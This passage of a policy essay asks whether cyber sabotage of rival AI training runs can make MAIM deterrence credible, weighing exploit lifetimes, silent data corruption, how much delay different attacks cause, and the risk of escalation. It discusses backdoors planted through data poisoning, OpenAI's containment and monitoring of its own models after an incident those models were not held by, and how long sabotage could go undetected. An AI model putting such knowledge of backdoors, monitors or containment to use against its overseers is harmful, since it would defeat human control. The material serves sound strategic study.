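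Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. Anthropic reported in its May 2026 *Project Glasswing* update that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that some volunteer maintainers of free software had asked it to report flaws more slowly. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, or about 12%. Aspen Digital concludes that AI models in general have sped up discovery without speeding up repair.

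A patch also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the repaired program with the old version. Anthropic warns that users often install patches long after release, and that models like Mythos Preview make it much quicker and cheaper to exploit flaws in the meantime. Some industrial equipment rarely gets updates. A government that has secretly kept a flaw for later use may therefore still be able to exploit it for a while after the patch comes out, especially against careless targets.

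It is less clear how much of the surge in discoveries is due to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, which mostly measure how well models build exploits, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at 262% above the 2025 level, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software that other AI tools had already checked.

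### Faster expiry, cheaper replacements

Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that more searching for flaws would reduce the persistence of exploits, because somebody else would be more likely to find any given flaw. Attackers would then lower their thresholds for using exploits and use them sooner. Prices would also fall, because supply would increase and each exploit would be worth less. Their prediction concerned a growing market for human hackers, but the reasoning applies just as well to AI.

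The threatener can also use AI to find flaws. The average number of exploits it holds is the number it finds each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. A state that finds two a year, each lasting five years, holds ten. If AI lets it find 20 a year but each lasts only six months, it still holds ten. Several of Anthropic's partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast, so a tenfold increase is plausible.

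The threat would then depend on the state's ability to keep finding flaws. Losing any one exploit would matter little, so the state would give up less by revealing one as a signal. But it would have to adapt each new exploit to the target's network and to the effect it had prepared within months, and its supply of exploits might run out. The curl result suggests that repeated AI searches can leave very little to find in a program that changes slowly. Axelrod and Iliev observe that new versions of software keep introducing new flaws, but developers can also search those versions before release.

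Nobody can yet say whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more in general. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI might change cyber conflict and finds that some favour attackers and others defenders. For a sabotage threat, the narrower question is which side AI helps more when the target is one of the best-equipped defenders in the world.

### When the target builds the AI

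A leading AI developer can search its own systems with models that nobody else has. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that support much of its infrastructure, and promises to scan any open-source package it adopts. The first members of Project Glasswing included Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Broadcom, which supply many of the chips and data centres used for training. These companies could therefore look for flaws in their chips and data centres before rival governments had a comparable model.

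The low repair rate for open-source software probably overstates how exposed an AI developer is. A developer with a good engineering team can repair its own copy of a program without waiting for a volunteer to fix it. Anthropic reports that business customers using its security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code.

A state that is behind in AI will find it hard to keep up. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The institute's previous estimate was eight months. At the newer rate, a state six months behind would have models less than half as capable by the institute's measure. Over a two-year wait, the target's models would become about 34 times as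 capable.

A lagging state would still have options for sabotage. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its closest intelligence partners no longer think anyone can confine powerful offensive AI to benign users. The attacker also needs only one route in, and the target may depend on suppliers that are slow to fix flaws in their equipment. Scanning code doesn't expose an employee working for a foreign government, so insiders may become relatively more valuable as software flaws get scarcer.

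Still, AI makes the vulnerability that MAIM relies on less mutual. A state with the best models can threaten a rival that is catching up and replace its own exploits as they expire. The rival has much more reason to fear being left behind, but its threats probably stop working sooner.

### The pressure to strike early

After the Mythos announcement, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* asked whether governments would now use their secret flaws before somebody patched them. The piece, whose author disclaims any substantial background in cybersecurity, also gives some reasons to doubt that they would. AI may not find the same flaws that human experts have been saving. An important use may be worth waiting for even if the flaw might be patched first. And a government that expects to have good AI tools soon may care less about its old stock.

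The last reason is weaker than it looks, because a government that can easily replace an exploit has less reason to rush to use it but also less reason to save it. Suppose persistence is 0.5 in the two-year example, but a threatener that loses its exploit has a 50% chance of finding a replacement in time. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the forbidden run matters 20 times as much as today's target, up from 10.

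This calculation includes only one downside of attacking, the loss of the exploit. Fear of retaliation will often be a much better reason to wait.

Exploits that are about to expire also weaken assurance, because the threatener has a reason to use them on a permitted training run while it still can.

The target can also create this pressure by accident. Suppose it announces that it will move all its training to new, thoroughly scanned equipment in March. If a threatener's attacks work only on the old equipment, they are very unlikely to work after March. The threatener has to attack before the move, find something else to threaten, or accept that it will soon be unable to reach the target. This can happen even if the target has crossed no red line and is upgrading only to keep out thieves.

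A threatener can avoid some of this by relying on things that change slowly, such as equipment that takes a year to replace, or on its ability to find new flaws. If it relies on a few particular exploits, the timing of its attack will probably depend partly on the target's maintenance schedule.

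## How much delay cyber sabotage can cause

If a cyberattack on a forbidden training run succeeds, the delay depends mostly on what the attack damaged. A crashed run may resume within minutes, while a broken piece of electrical equipment could close a data centre for half a year.

Whether a delay matters depends on how far ahead the target is. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says the United States has ten times China's computing power and estimates that this gives it a lead of one to two years. If that is right, Chinese sabotage that delayed American developers by a month would change very little, and American sabotage would only have to preserve an existing lead.

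### Crashes

Operators notice a crash at once, and checkpoints limit the work lost. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, found that 23 abnormal stops lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each, with two or three hours lost in the worst cases. At that average, it would take almost 9,000 crashes to delay training by a year.

Larger clusters break down more often. Training of Meta's Llama 3 stopped about every three hours over 54 days, according to *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing. In clusters of about 100,000 GPUs, something fails roughly every 18 minutes and an ordinary recovery stalls the whole job for about ten minutes, according to figures cited in *PHOENIX* (2026). Checkpoints there are typically 33 minutes apart. If failures come at random, a run that returned to its last checkpoint after each failure would have a 16% chance of reaching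 the next checkpoint without another failure.

Developers working at that scale therefore need other ways to keep a training run going. The system in *PHOENIX* replaces a broken machine with a working one, so the run doesn't have to repeat everything since the last checkpoint. If an operation can already handle 80 breakdowns a day, one more caused by sabotage will hardly delay it.

### Corruption that goes unnoticed

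A saboteur would do better to spoil the model while the run appears normal. Something similar happens by accident in silent data corruption, when a faulty chip produces a wrong answer without an error message. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the team behind Google's Gemini expected such faults to affect its training every week or two. The damage may appear later as a jump in the loss, or stay hidden and make the finished model worse.

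*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) tested machines with real faults of this kind. During pretraining, the loss stayed close to that of a healthy machine even as the weights drifted from the correct ones. Most models fine-tuned on the faulty machines performed about as well as usual. But on a few machines the loss jumped during fine-tuning, and in some cases the weights became useless.

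Engineers can often undo this damage with little lost work if they catch it early. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a detector that flags suspicious changes to the weights, after which the system repeats the latest training step. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, which are far smaller than frontier models. The detector is also meant to catch accidental corruption, and a saboteur who knew about it would try to cause damage that it misses.

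If the detector misses the damage, checkpoints limit the loss. Suppose a training run should take 90 days. Something starts corrupting the model on day 40, and the engineers notice on day 50. They discard ten days of work, spend five days finding and repairing the cause, and resume from the day-40 checkpoint. The run finishes 15 days late. The delay is the time the corruption goes unnoticed plus the time for repairs, provided that a clean checkpoint survives.

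| Unnoticed for | Repairs take | Delay | Successes needed for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 2 days | about 183 |
| 10 days | 5 days | 15 days | about 24 |
| 30 days | 10 days | 40 days | about 9 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 120 days | about 3 |

If each success caused 15 days of delay, the saboteur would have to succeed about every 19 days for 15 months to cause a year's delay. The engineers would also get better at finding sabotage. If each success halved the time that the next one went unnoticed, but repairs still took five days, a year's delay would require 69 successes. If each success also halved the next repair time, the total delay would never reach 30 days, however often the saboteur succeeded.

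The bottom row of the table describes the most dangerous case. Either nobody finds the corruption until the run ends, or engineers find it earlier but can't tell when it began, so they may distrust every checkpoint and start again. In both situations, the damage has to be serious enough to matter but slight enough to escape notice for weeks. A saboteur probably couldn't often manage both, according to MIRI's essay, because developers track a model's performance meticulously during pretraining and can go back to the last good version.

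A leading developer can lose a couple of weeks of training and carry on, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In July, an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain OpenAI's most capable systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it resumed training both times. These pauses were less disruptive than sabotage, since OpenAI chose when to stop and lost no finished work, but together they lasted about as long as the delay from two successful attacks in the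 example, at 15 days each.

### Power, cooling and broken equipment

A data centre that loses power or cooling has to stop almost at once. The outage is obvious to everyone, and the training run resumes when power or cooling returns. If nothing has broken, the target loses the length of the outage plus the time needed to restart.

The target can't easily move a large training run elsewhere in the meantime. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports estimated power draws of 751 megawatts for Project Rainier, the Indiana site Amazon built for Anthropic, and 295 megawatts for the Stargate site in Abilene. Older data centres weren't designed for the power that AI racks draw and can't take over the work without being rebuilt.

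Broken equipment takes the longest to repair. The best-known estimate comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose firm, Gladstone AI, advises the American government. For the report, former special forces operators toured a data centre that had cost about $2 billion and looked for weak points. One judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. When the Harrises asked the site's head of security how long recovery would take, the answer was "A year? Six months at least."

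This estimate concerns a physical attack. It shows how long a site might stay closed after a critical part breaks, whatever the cause, but it isn't evidence that hackers could cause the same damage. Many critical parts are on back order for years, and some come mainly or only from China. Harris and Harris also say simple, cheap additions to the building would stop the cheapest versions of the attack.

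Hackers can sometimes break machinery, as they did with Stuxnet, but reaching enough of it is harder. MIRI's essay points out that AI hardware is spread over many sites, varies in make, and belongs to different organisations. Engineers who notice an attack spreading can also stop it from reaching all the hardware by cutting the power.

Losing one site delays a company much less if it has others. Suppose a 90-day run uses four equal sites and one closes on the first day. If the run can continue on the remaining three, it takes 120 days. A company with a single site would have to wait six months or more for repairs.

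The threatener could also delay the supply of new chips or electrical equipment, perhaps by disrupting the factories that make them. This would not affect a training run already under way, but it would delay a run that needs next year's chips by roughly as long as the hold-up lasted. The target would first see late deliveries, which are hard to distinguish from an ordinary shortage, and would recover when the supplier caught up or another took over. China might not need hackers to cause such delays. Harris and Harris expect Chinese manufacturers to quietly send generators and transformers to China's own projects first, while American customers wait longer and longer.

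### Flaws found only after training

Checkpoints don't help much if the flaw was in the training data from the beginning. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents that teach a model something harmful. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models and their training data grew. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Here, a chosen phrase made the model produce gibberish. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more data. A hundred poisoned documents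 were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues designed their backdoor to make a model produce nonsense after one odd phrase and to leave its other behaviour alone. A model with this backdoor is otherwise just as capable, and would still write code and automate research. Help Net Security, describing a model of national AI power by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, therefore goes well beyond the evidence when it concludes that poisoning is a cheap way to sabotage a rival's AI.

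Ruining a model's general ability is a different task. The largest model in the experiment learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which about 420,000 were poisoned. That was enough to teach it one new, very distinctive habit, but the experiment gives no evidence that it would be enough to make the model bad at mathematics, which it learns from a vast number of examples the attacker hasn't touched.

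Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether such backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product, or whether more complicated behaviours require more poisoned data. When they continued training some models on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. Frontier models also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

A developer that finds a flaw after training may be able to remove it with further training. If it can't, it has to repeat the run. Investigating for a month and then repeating a 90-day run would cause a delay of about four months, which is the longest that a single act of corrupting a model is likely to cause. But the saboteur can't easily tell from outside whether the sabotage has worked, so a government relying on it might discover that it had failed only when the rival started using the model.

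### Would doubt stop a state from using its model?

Poisoning a model might help the threatener more through the doubt it creates than through direct damage. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, because testers don't know which input triggers it. A government that suspected a backdoor might hesitate to connect the model to its weapons or use it to design the next one, even if the model had no backdoor.

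How far doubt deters depends on what the model is for. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a dangerous backdoor, *U* what the government gains by using a sound model, and *L* what it loses if a backdoor goes off. It should use the model if

(1 − *p*) × *U* > *p* × *L*.

If *p* is 5%, doubt deters only uses where the possible loss is more than 19 times the gain. Control of nuclear weapons may well meet that standard, but most research doesn't, because people can check a chip design or a mathematical proof before they rely on it.

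Doubt would thus lower the value of finishing the run (*V* in the earlier model) without stopping the race. A government that wants AI mainly for military command might lose much of that value. But a state that fears falling behind would probably still use a suspect model for research and give up some of its lead to test it. If permitted models also came under suspicion, the doubt would give the target no reason to respect the red line.

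### Speed, intensity and control

Some of these effects would cause serious delay, but the threatener has to produce the right one at the right time. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that cyber operations are bad at this for a structural reason. They work by secretly exploiting the enemy's own systems, which takes effort and limits three things:

- **Speed** is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect.
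- **Intensity** is how severely the operation affects each target and how many targets it affects.
- **Control** is how well the attacker commands the system it has entered and the effects it produces there.

Cyber sabotage tends to involve a trade-off between speed, strength and predictability. An attacker in a hurry has less time to learn the system, so the effect is weaker or less predictable. An attacker that aims for a large effect risks discovery before it is ready, and Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare that a victim that discovers the intrusion can end it by fairly simple means. Maschmeyer tested the theory of this trade-off on five major Russian operations against Ukraine and found that they had limited strategic value.

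A threat against a training run needs speed, intensity and control at the same time. It needs speed because the run will end, perhaps within weeks, and intensity because a crash delays the target by only minutes. It needs control because the threatener has promised to damage forbidden runs and spare permitted ones, and because malware that spread from a data centre to a hospital could start a much larger conflict. The threatener can make up for a lack of speed by preparing for years, but its exploits may stop working in the meantime.

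Healey (2022) objected that the theory's case for the limited value of cyber operations leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that such operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. If that is right, it weakens the case for MAIM, since few goals would be more important or urgent than stopping a rival from building superintelligence.

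Another objection is that operations may be slow because of bad organisation. War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, spends weeks or months on operations that could help within hours because it inherited its methods from a patient spying agency. If so, better training and more authority for junior commanders could make it faster. That might save a few weeks, which is a lot when the whole training run lasts 19 days, but the hackers still wouldn't know what their attack would do to a system they have never seen from inside.

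### Could AI make the effects bigger?

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons why cyberweapons have almost always had only tactical uses: attackers struggle to predict the weapons' effects with confidence, secrecy rules hinder their use, and there are too few experts to mount sophisticated attacks at scale.

The delay from a cyberattack is especially hard to predict when the target is AI training. A hacking unit can't practise on a copy of a 100,000-GPU cluster the way an air force can test a bomb on a concrete wall. It also has to predict what the target's engineers will do. The same attack might delay training by an afternoon if somebody had stored a clean checkpoint elsewhere, or by three months if nobody had.

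Sulmeyer expects AI to expand the strategic potential of cyberattacks, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts. CNAS (2025) made a similar argument, noting that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this, finding that by April 2026 AI had made offensive skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, people given AI tools almost never solved the harder hacking challenges, and the tools made no statistically significant difference.

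With more expertise, a threatener that could once prepare an attack on one data centre might prepare attacks on 20 at once, each fitted to different equipment. This could ease Maschmeyer's trade-off, since the attacker would need less time for the same intensity. The threatener's predictions should improve more slowly. An AI agent can study a network much faster than a person, but it still has to get into the network first, and it can't see the target's emergency plans if they aren't stored there.

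AI helps the target's engineers as well as the saboteur. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If AI lets a saboteur attack twice as often but also halves the time it takes to notice corruption and repair it, the total delay stays the same.

### How exposed are the developers?

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for their 2025 report and believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI developer in the United States. One researcher told them of a running joke that the researcher's company was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that a former OpenAI researcher described vulnerabilities to the brothers, one of which had gone unrepaired for months after somebody reported it internally. Perrigo also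 writes that attackers once targeted a component at a major company's data centre and would have closed the site for months if they had succeeded.

Outsiders can check very little of this because the published report blacks out the most important details and many of its sources are anonymous. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its security appeared outdated. The report is most convincing about spying, but a spy who can copy files can't necessarily alter them or damage the equipment.

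Theft could still make a short delay much more valuable. Harris and Harris describe a scenario in which an American company gets close to superintelligence, and China steals what it needs to catch up, deniably sabotages the company, and finishes the work itself. Once the two sides were level, a 15-day delay would put China in front. But this is a plan for winning the race, and a target that expected it would have less reason to believe that holding back would keep it safe.

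Security has improved since that report, partly because companies have started to worry about their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said in November 2026 that frontier training now runs with no live internet access, a change that Campbell (2026) had reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI said in August that it had designed its network so that breaking into one job or service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

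OpenAI built these barriers to contain its models, but they also make it harder for foreign hackers to break in. They still let in employees, software updates, new hardware and training data, and Stuxnet reached machines with no internet connection. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* says OpenAI also monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. But that monitoring is meant to detect misbehaving models and might miss a technician working for another government.

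Spreading training over several sites also helps the target because, although an intruder has more places to get in, each successful attack does less damage. If the sites use different equipment, an attack prepared for one may fail at another. Storing copies of checkpoints at a separate site, on machines that the training network can't change, would protect the target against most of the table's bottom row.

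Harris and Harris think that a superintelligence project would need the strictest protection, a security standard designed to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, with completely isolated networks and routine inspection of every device. That standard is far off, and a former Israeli intelligence hacker told them that meeting it would be "really hard". It would also slow the project. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work it monitors. A project protected this thoroughly may lose more time to its own precautions than to any single attack.

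### What if an attack destroyed the chips?

A published model of military strikes on American and Chinese AI infrastructure gives a rough upper limit on the delay cyber sabotage could cause, since missiles can destroy chips that most cyberattacks would leave intact. The model forecasts each country's computing power and how quickly its algorithms will improve. It then removes some of the chips and calculates how much later the country reaches a given level of AI.

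Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's chips in a single campaign has little effect because the industry is growing so fast. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year and an attack cuts it from 100 units to 10. If new chips keep arriving as planned, the country has 110 units a year later instead of 200, which puts it about ten months behind. Three years after the attack, it has 710 units instead of 800 and is only two months behind.

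Attacking the factories that make advanced chips causes a peak delay almost ten times as long as attacking data centres, because it reduces the country's future supply of chips. But it works best when done years in advance. By the time a state has clear evidence that its rival is close to superintelligence, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking data centres and factories together keeps the delay from shrinking so quickly. In the most extreme scenario, sabotage destroys 90% of the country's chips and then 90% of every month's new ones, indefinitely.

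Across the scenarios, cyber sabotage causes a delay of roughly one to five years. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence cause a delay of at most three years. The attacker would also have to hit several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country.

The country under attack can recover much of the lost time by taking over the surviving chips. If it gives 90% of them to its leading developer, to use entirely for research, it almost cancels out the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a smaller attack on the factories alone, the leading developer may have more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

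These results depend on forecasts and on the strong assumption that the country keeps building at its planned pace whatever it costs. Private investors might refuse to pay for data centres that a foreign state keeps destroying, and if the government didn't replace their money, the delay would be longer. The model also covers only computing power, so it leaves out attacks on researchers or their work.

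A cyberattack that idled half of a country's AI chips for a month would be an extraordinary feat, but the country would lose only about two weeks of computing. To cause as much delay as the missiles, hackers would have to disable dozens of sites and keep them disabled for years while the owners searched for the cause. MIRI's essay reports that in two series of war games, players acting for the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued more slowly. Abecassis hadn't yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development altogether, though the sample was small.

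### When training gets cheaper

As algorithms improve, training a model of a given ability takes less computing, so a target that has to repeat a training run can do it faster the second time.

Suppose an attack wrecks a 90-day training run on its last day and also breaks equipment that takes six months to repair. If the second run also took 90 days, the target would finish 270 days late. If better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third each year, the second run would take only 40 days, and the target would finish 220 days late. If the target's computing power also doubled every seven months, as the computing power of the largest AI site has done, the second run would take 17 days and the delay would fall to about 197 days, of which 180 would be repair time. Faster training therefore makes it less worthwhile to spoil a model, and leaves long-lasting damage to equipment as the main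 way to cause a serious delay.

Efficiency improvements also increase the number of sites that the threatener has to reach. At the same rate of improvement, a model that needs 100,000 chips this year needs about 33,000 next year and 11,000 the year after. A state could watch and perhaps infiltrate the handful of sites that can host a 100,000-chip run, but it would have much more trouble doing so at every site that can host an 11,000-chip run.

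Rapid progress might make sabotage very valuable to the threatener, even if it could never delay a rival by a year. If two states are only two weeks apart as they approach fully automated AI research, a single act of sabotage that causes a 15-day delay could change which of them gets there first. But a target in such a close race also has the most to lose by stopping, so the threat of a two-week delay would be unlikely to persuade it to stop.

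## Whether a state would carry out the threat and risk escalation

A state that can sabotage a rival's training run may still decide not to, for fear of retaliation. The rival probably has hackers and missiles, perhaps nuclear weapons too, and can threaten to use them against anyone who interferes. The rival's estimate of *w*, the chance that the state attacks after detecting a forbidden run, therefore depends on how much retaliation it thinks the state is willing to risk.

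### From a spoiled training run to military force

Suppose China secretly corrupts a training run at an American company. The company discards a few weeks of work and restarts. If its engineers blame faulty chips, China has delayed the training without political consequences.

Now suppose the engineers find the intruder's code and tell the government. American hackers retaliate by damaging a Chinese training run. Chinese and American AI companies tighten their security, which leaves the electricity supply as the easier target. China cuts the power to an American data centre, but the blackout spreads to a nearby city and shuts down hospitals and banks. The United States responds with a missile strike on the unit it holds responsible.

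Either government could stop at any point in this invented sequence.

| Stage | How China could stop | How the United States could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Covert interference | Settle for one delay | Repair the damage without looking for a culprit |
| Discovery | Withdraw its hackers | Remove the intruders and complain in private |
| Reply in kind | Treat the two attacks as cancelling out | Announce that it has finished retaliating |
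| Attack on power or commercial services | Restore service and call the wider blackout a mistake | Impose sanctions or demand talks |
| Military force | Accept a ceasefire without striking back | Limit itself to one strike and offer a ceasefire |

Escalation is easiest to stop early because few people know that anything has happened. After a blackout, voters know, and a president who does nothing looks weak. Even the exchange of cyberattacks may be hard to end, because each government sees its own losses much more clearly than the other's. If China thinks it was set back two months and the United States thinks it was only two weeks, they won't agree that they are even.

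Escalation all the way to war may still be unlikely. Suppose the sabotage has a 50% chance of being discovered, discovery has a 50% chance of leading to a reply in kind, that reply has a 30% chance of leading to an attack on power or services, and that attack has a 20% chance of leading to military force. The chance of escalation to military force is then 1.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2).

### How much risk is worth taking?

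Whether a 1.5% chance of war is acceptable depends on what the sabotage would achieve. Let *D* be the loss that the threatener expects if its rival finishes the AI, and *f* the fraction of that loss that a successful attack prevents. As before, *e* is the chance that the attack succeeds. Let *x* be the chance that it leads to war, and *K* the cost of the war to the threatener. Ignoring all other costs, it should attack only if

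*e* × *f* × *D* > *x* × *K*.

With *e* at 0.5:

| Share of the loss prevented (*f*) | Chance of war (*x*) | Attacking pays only if the loss (*D*) exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 3% of the cost of war |
| 100% | 20% | 40% of the cost of war |
| 5% | 1.5% | 60% of the cost of war |
| 5% | 20% | 8 times the cost of war |

A government that could permanently stop a rival's superintelligence might reasonably accept even the higher risk of war. But a successful cyberattack may delay training by only a few weeks, which would prevent little of the loss unless the race was very close. In the bottom row, the threatener would have to fear the rival's AI eight times as much as the war. If an attack would cause only a short delay, the threatener therefore has less reason to carry it out, and the target has less to fear from it.

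### Deterring the saboteur

The target can try to move the threatener into the lower rows by promising retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with the credibility of MAIM. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, in which the first Trump administration indicated that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government considering sabotage might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

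Wildeford and Delaney sketch a strategy for the United States based on this idea. The United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden those projects, and make it hard for China to see how far they had progressed or where to strike. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than living under MAIM without well-coordinated red lines.

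The promise of massive retaliation is also hard to believe. A president is very unlikely to start a nuclear war because a company lost three weeks of training progress. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review reserved the nuclear option for extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilians or infrastructure. A stalled training run probably wouldn't qualify, although a long blackout might. Still, the promise can matter without being very believable. If the threatener sees a 50% chance of discovery and a 40% chance that the target would then use force, it faces a 20% risk of war, as in the second and fourth rows.

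A promise to reply in kind is easier to believe, and its effect depends on why the other state wants to attack. Suppose the United States is three months ahead of China and each country's sabotage delays the other by 15 days. The American lead is still three months, so China has gained nothing if it attacked because it feared falling behind. But if it feared that someone would lose control of a superintelligent AI, it got what it wanted, because both projects slowed down. The promise should therefore be a much stronger deterrent to a state that cares mainly about the balance of power than to one that fears the technology itself.

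Theft is a milder option for a state that fears falling behind. In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM says that stealing a rival's weights is arguably "maiming" too, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft also damages nothing, and states already spy on one another all the time. But it doesn't help a state whose main fear is that the AI will escape control, because afterwards two states have the AI instead of one.

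### Evidence that cyber operations rarely escalate

Research on cyber conflict gives a state some reason to think it could carry out the threat without causing escalation. Borghard and Lonergan argued in a 2019 article that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. A government that wants to retaliate by cyberattack may not have a suitable one ready. Even if it does, the effects are uncertain and often small, and using it may reveal access that is worth more for spying. The government could retaliate with military force instead, but the damage from a cyberattack is rarely bad enough to justify that.

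In the hypothetical sequence, this reasoning applies mainly to the retaliatory cyberattack. American hackers might have no way into a Chinese training cluster when they needed one, and the months spent finding a way in would give both governments time to calm down. Lonergan's *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* adds that secrecy and plausible deniability create breathing room. A government that hasn't publicly accused anyone is under less pressure to respond.

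Ordinary people also seem to treat cyberattacks as less serious than other attacks. In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how the United States should respond to an attack, varying whether it was cyber, conventional or nuclear. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack, even when the damage was the same. This suggests that people react to the kind of weapon as well as the harm it does, so a government might face less public pressure to retaliate if a cyberattack sabotaged its training run than if a bomb hit its data center.

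Other experiments have asked people to choose a state's actions. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey experiment in which 800 people recruited online chose to limit escalation about 43% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that states prefer not to rush into cyber conflict, but 43% is less than half, and the result seemed to depend on the state's type of government. The same researchers ran a game called Netwar, set in a weak and corrupt country, with more mixed results. Players representing the government tended to use cyberattacks against domestic opponents, who responded by using leaks to blackmail the government.

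*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the most relevant wargame, in which 580 players worked in teams as the leaders of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber exploit against the rival's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable. They tested whether uncertainty about technology makes leaders strike first or makes them cautious, and whether certainty makes them aggressive.

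Teams that feared for their own command systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams that were too confident in their exploits posed the greater danger, because overconfidence encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. Some teams also responded to vulnerability by delegating or automating launch authority, which could make an accidental launch more likely.

These results are only partly reassuring for MAIM. Under MAIM, every AI power is supposed to accept that its systems are vulnerable, and the results suggest that a state won't panic merely because they are. But a state that threatens sabotage must also believe its exploits will work, and in the wargame that confidence was more dangerous than knowing one's own systems were vulnerable.

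### Why an AI project may be different

Most of this evidence concerns disputes in which neither side expected to lose everything. A government has much less reason to hold back if it believes a rival's training run will end its own independence, and so does the rival if it believes the run will guarantee its security.

The historical record is also skewed because governments usually approve cyber operations that they expect to stay contained. If researchers found 100 past operations against important targets and none had led to war, they could be 95% confident that the risk of war from another operation of the same kind was below about 3%. That estimate would not apply to an attempt to stop a superpower from building superintelligence, which would be a different kind of operation. The earlier operations may have stayed contained because nobody attempted anything like it.

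Exercises about AI races give more worrying results. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants advise a simulated US national security adviser during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, Two Moonshots, participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Their disagreement with other participants was therefore partly about how much AGI is worth, which experience with ordinary hacking cannot settle.

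In the board game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has been growing. Players lose nothing real by starting a war, so the game may exaggerate how willing real governments would be to start one. But the same objection applies to the games and surveys in which people showed restraint.

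Game theory offers another reason to expect sabotage. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with the United States and China in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both acted selfishly. In the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the model predicts that the two countries will sabotage each other.

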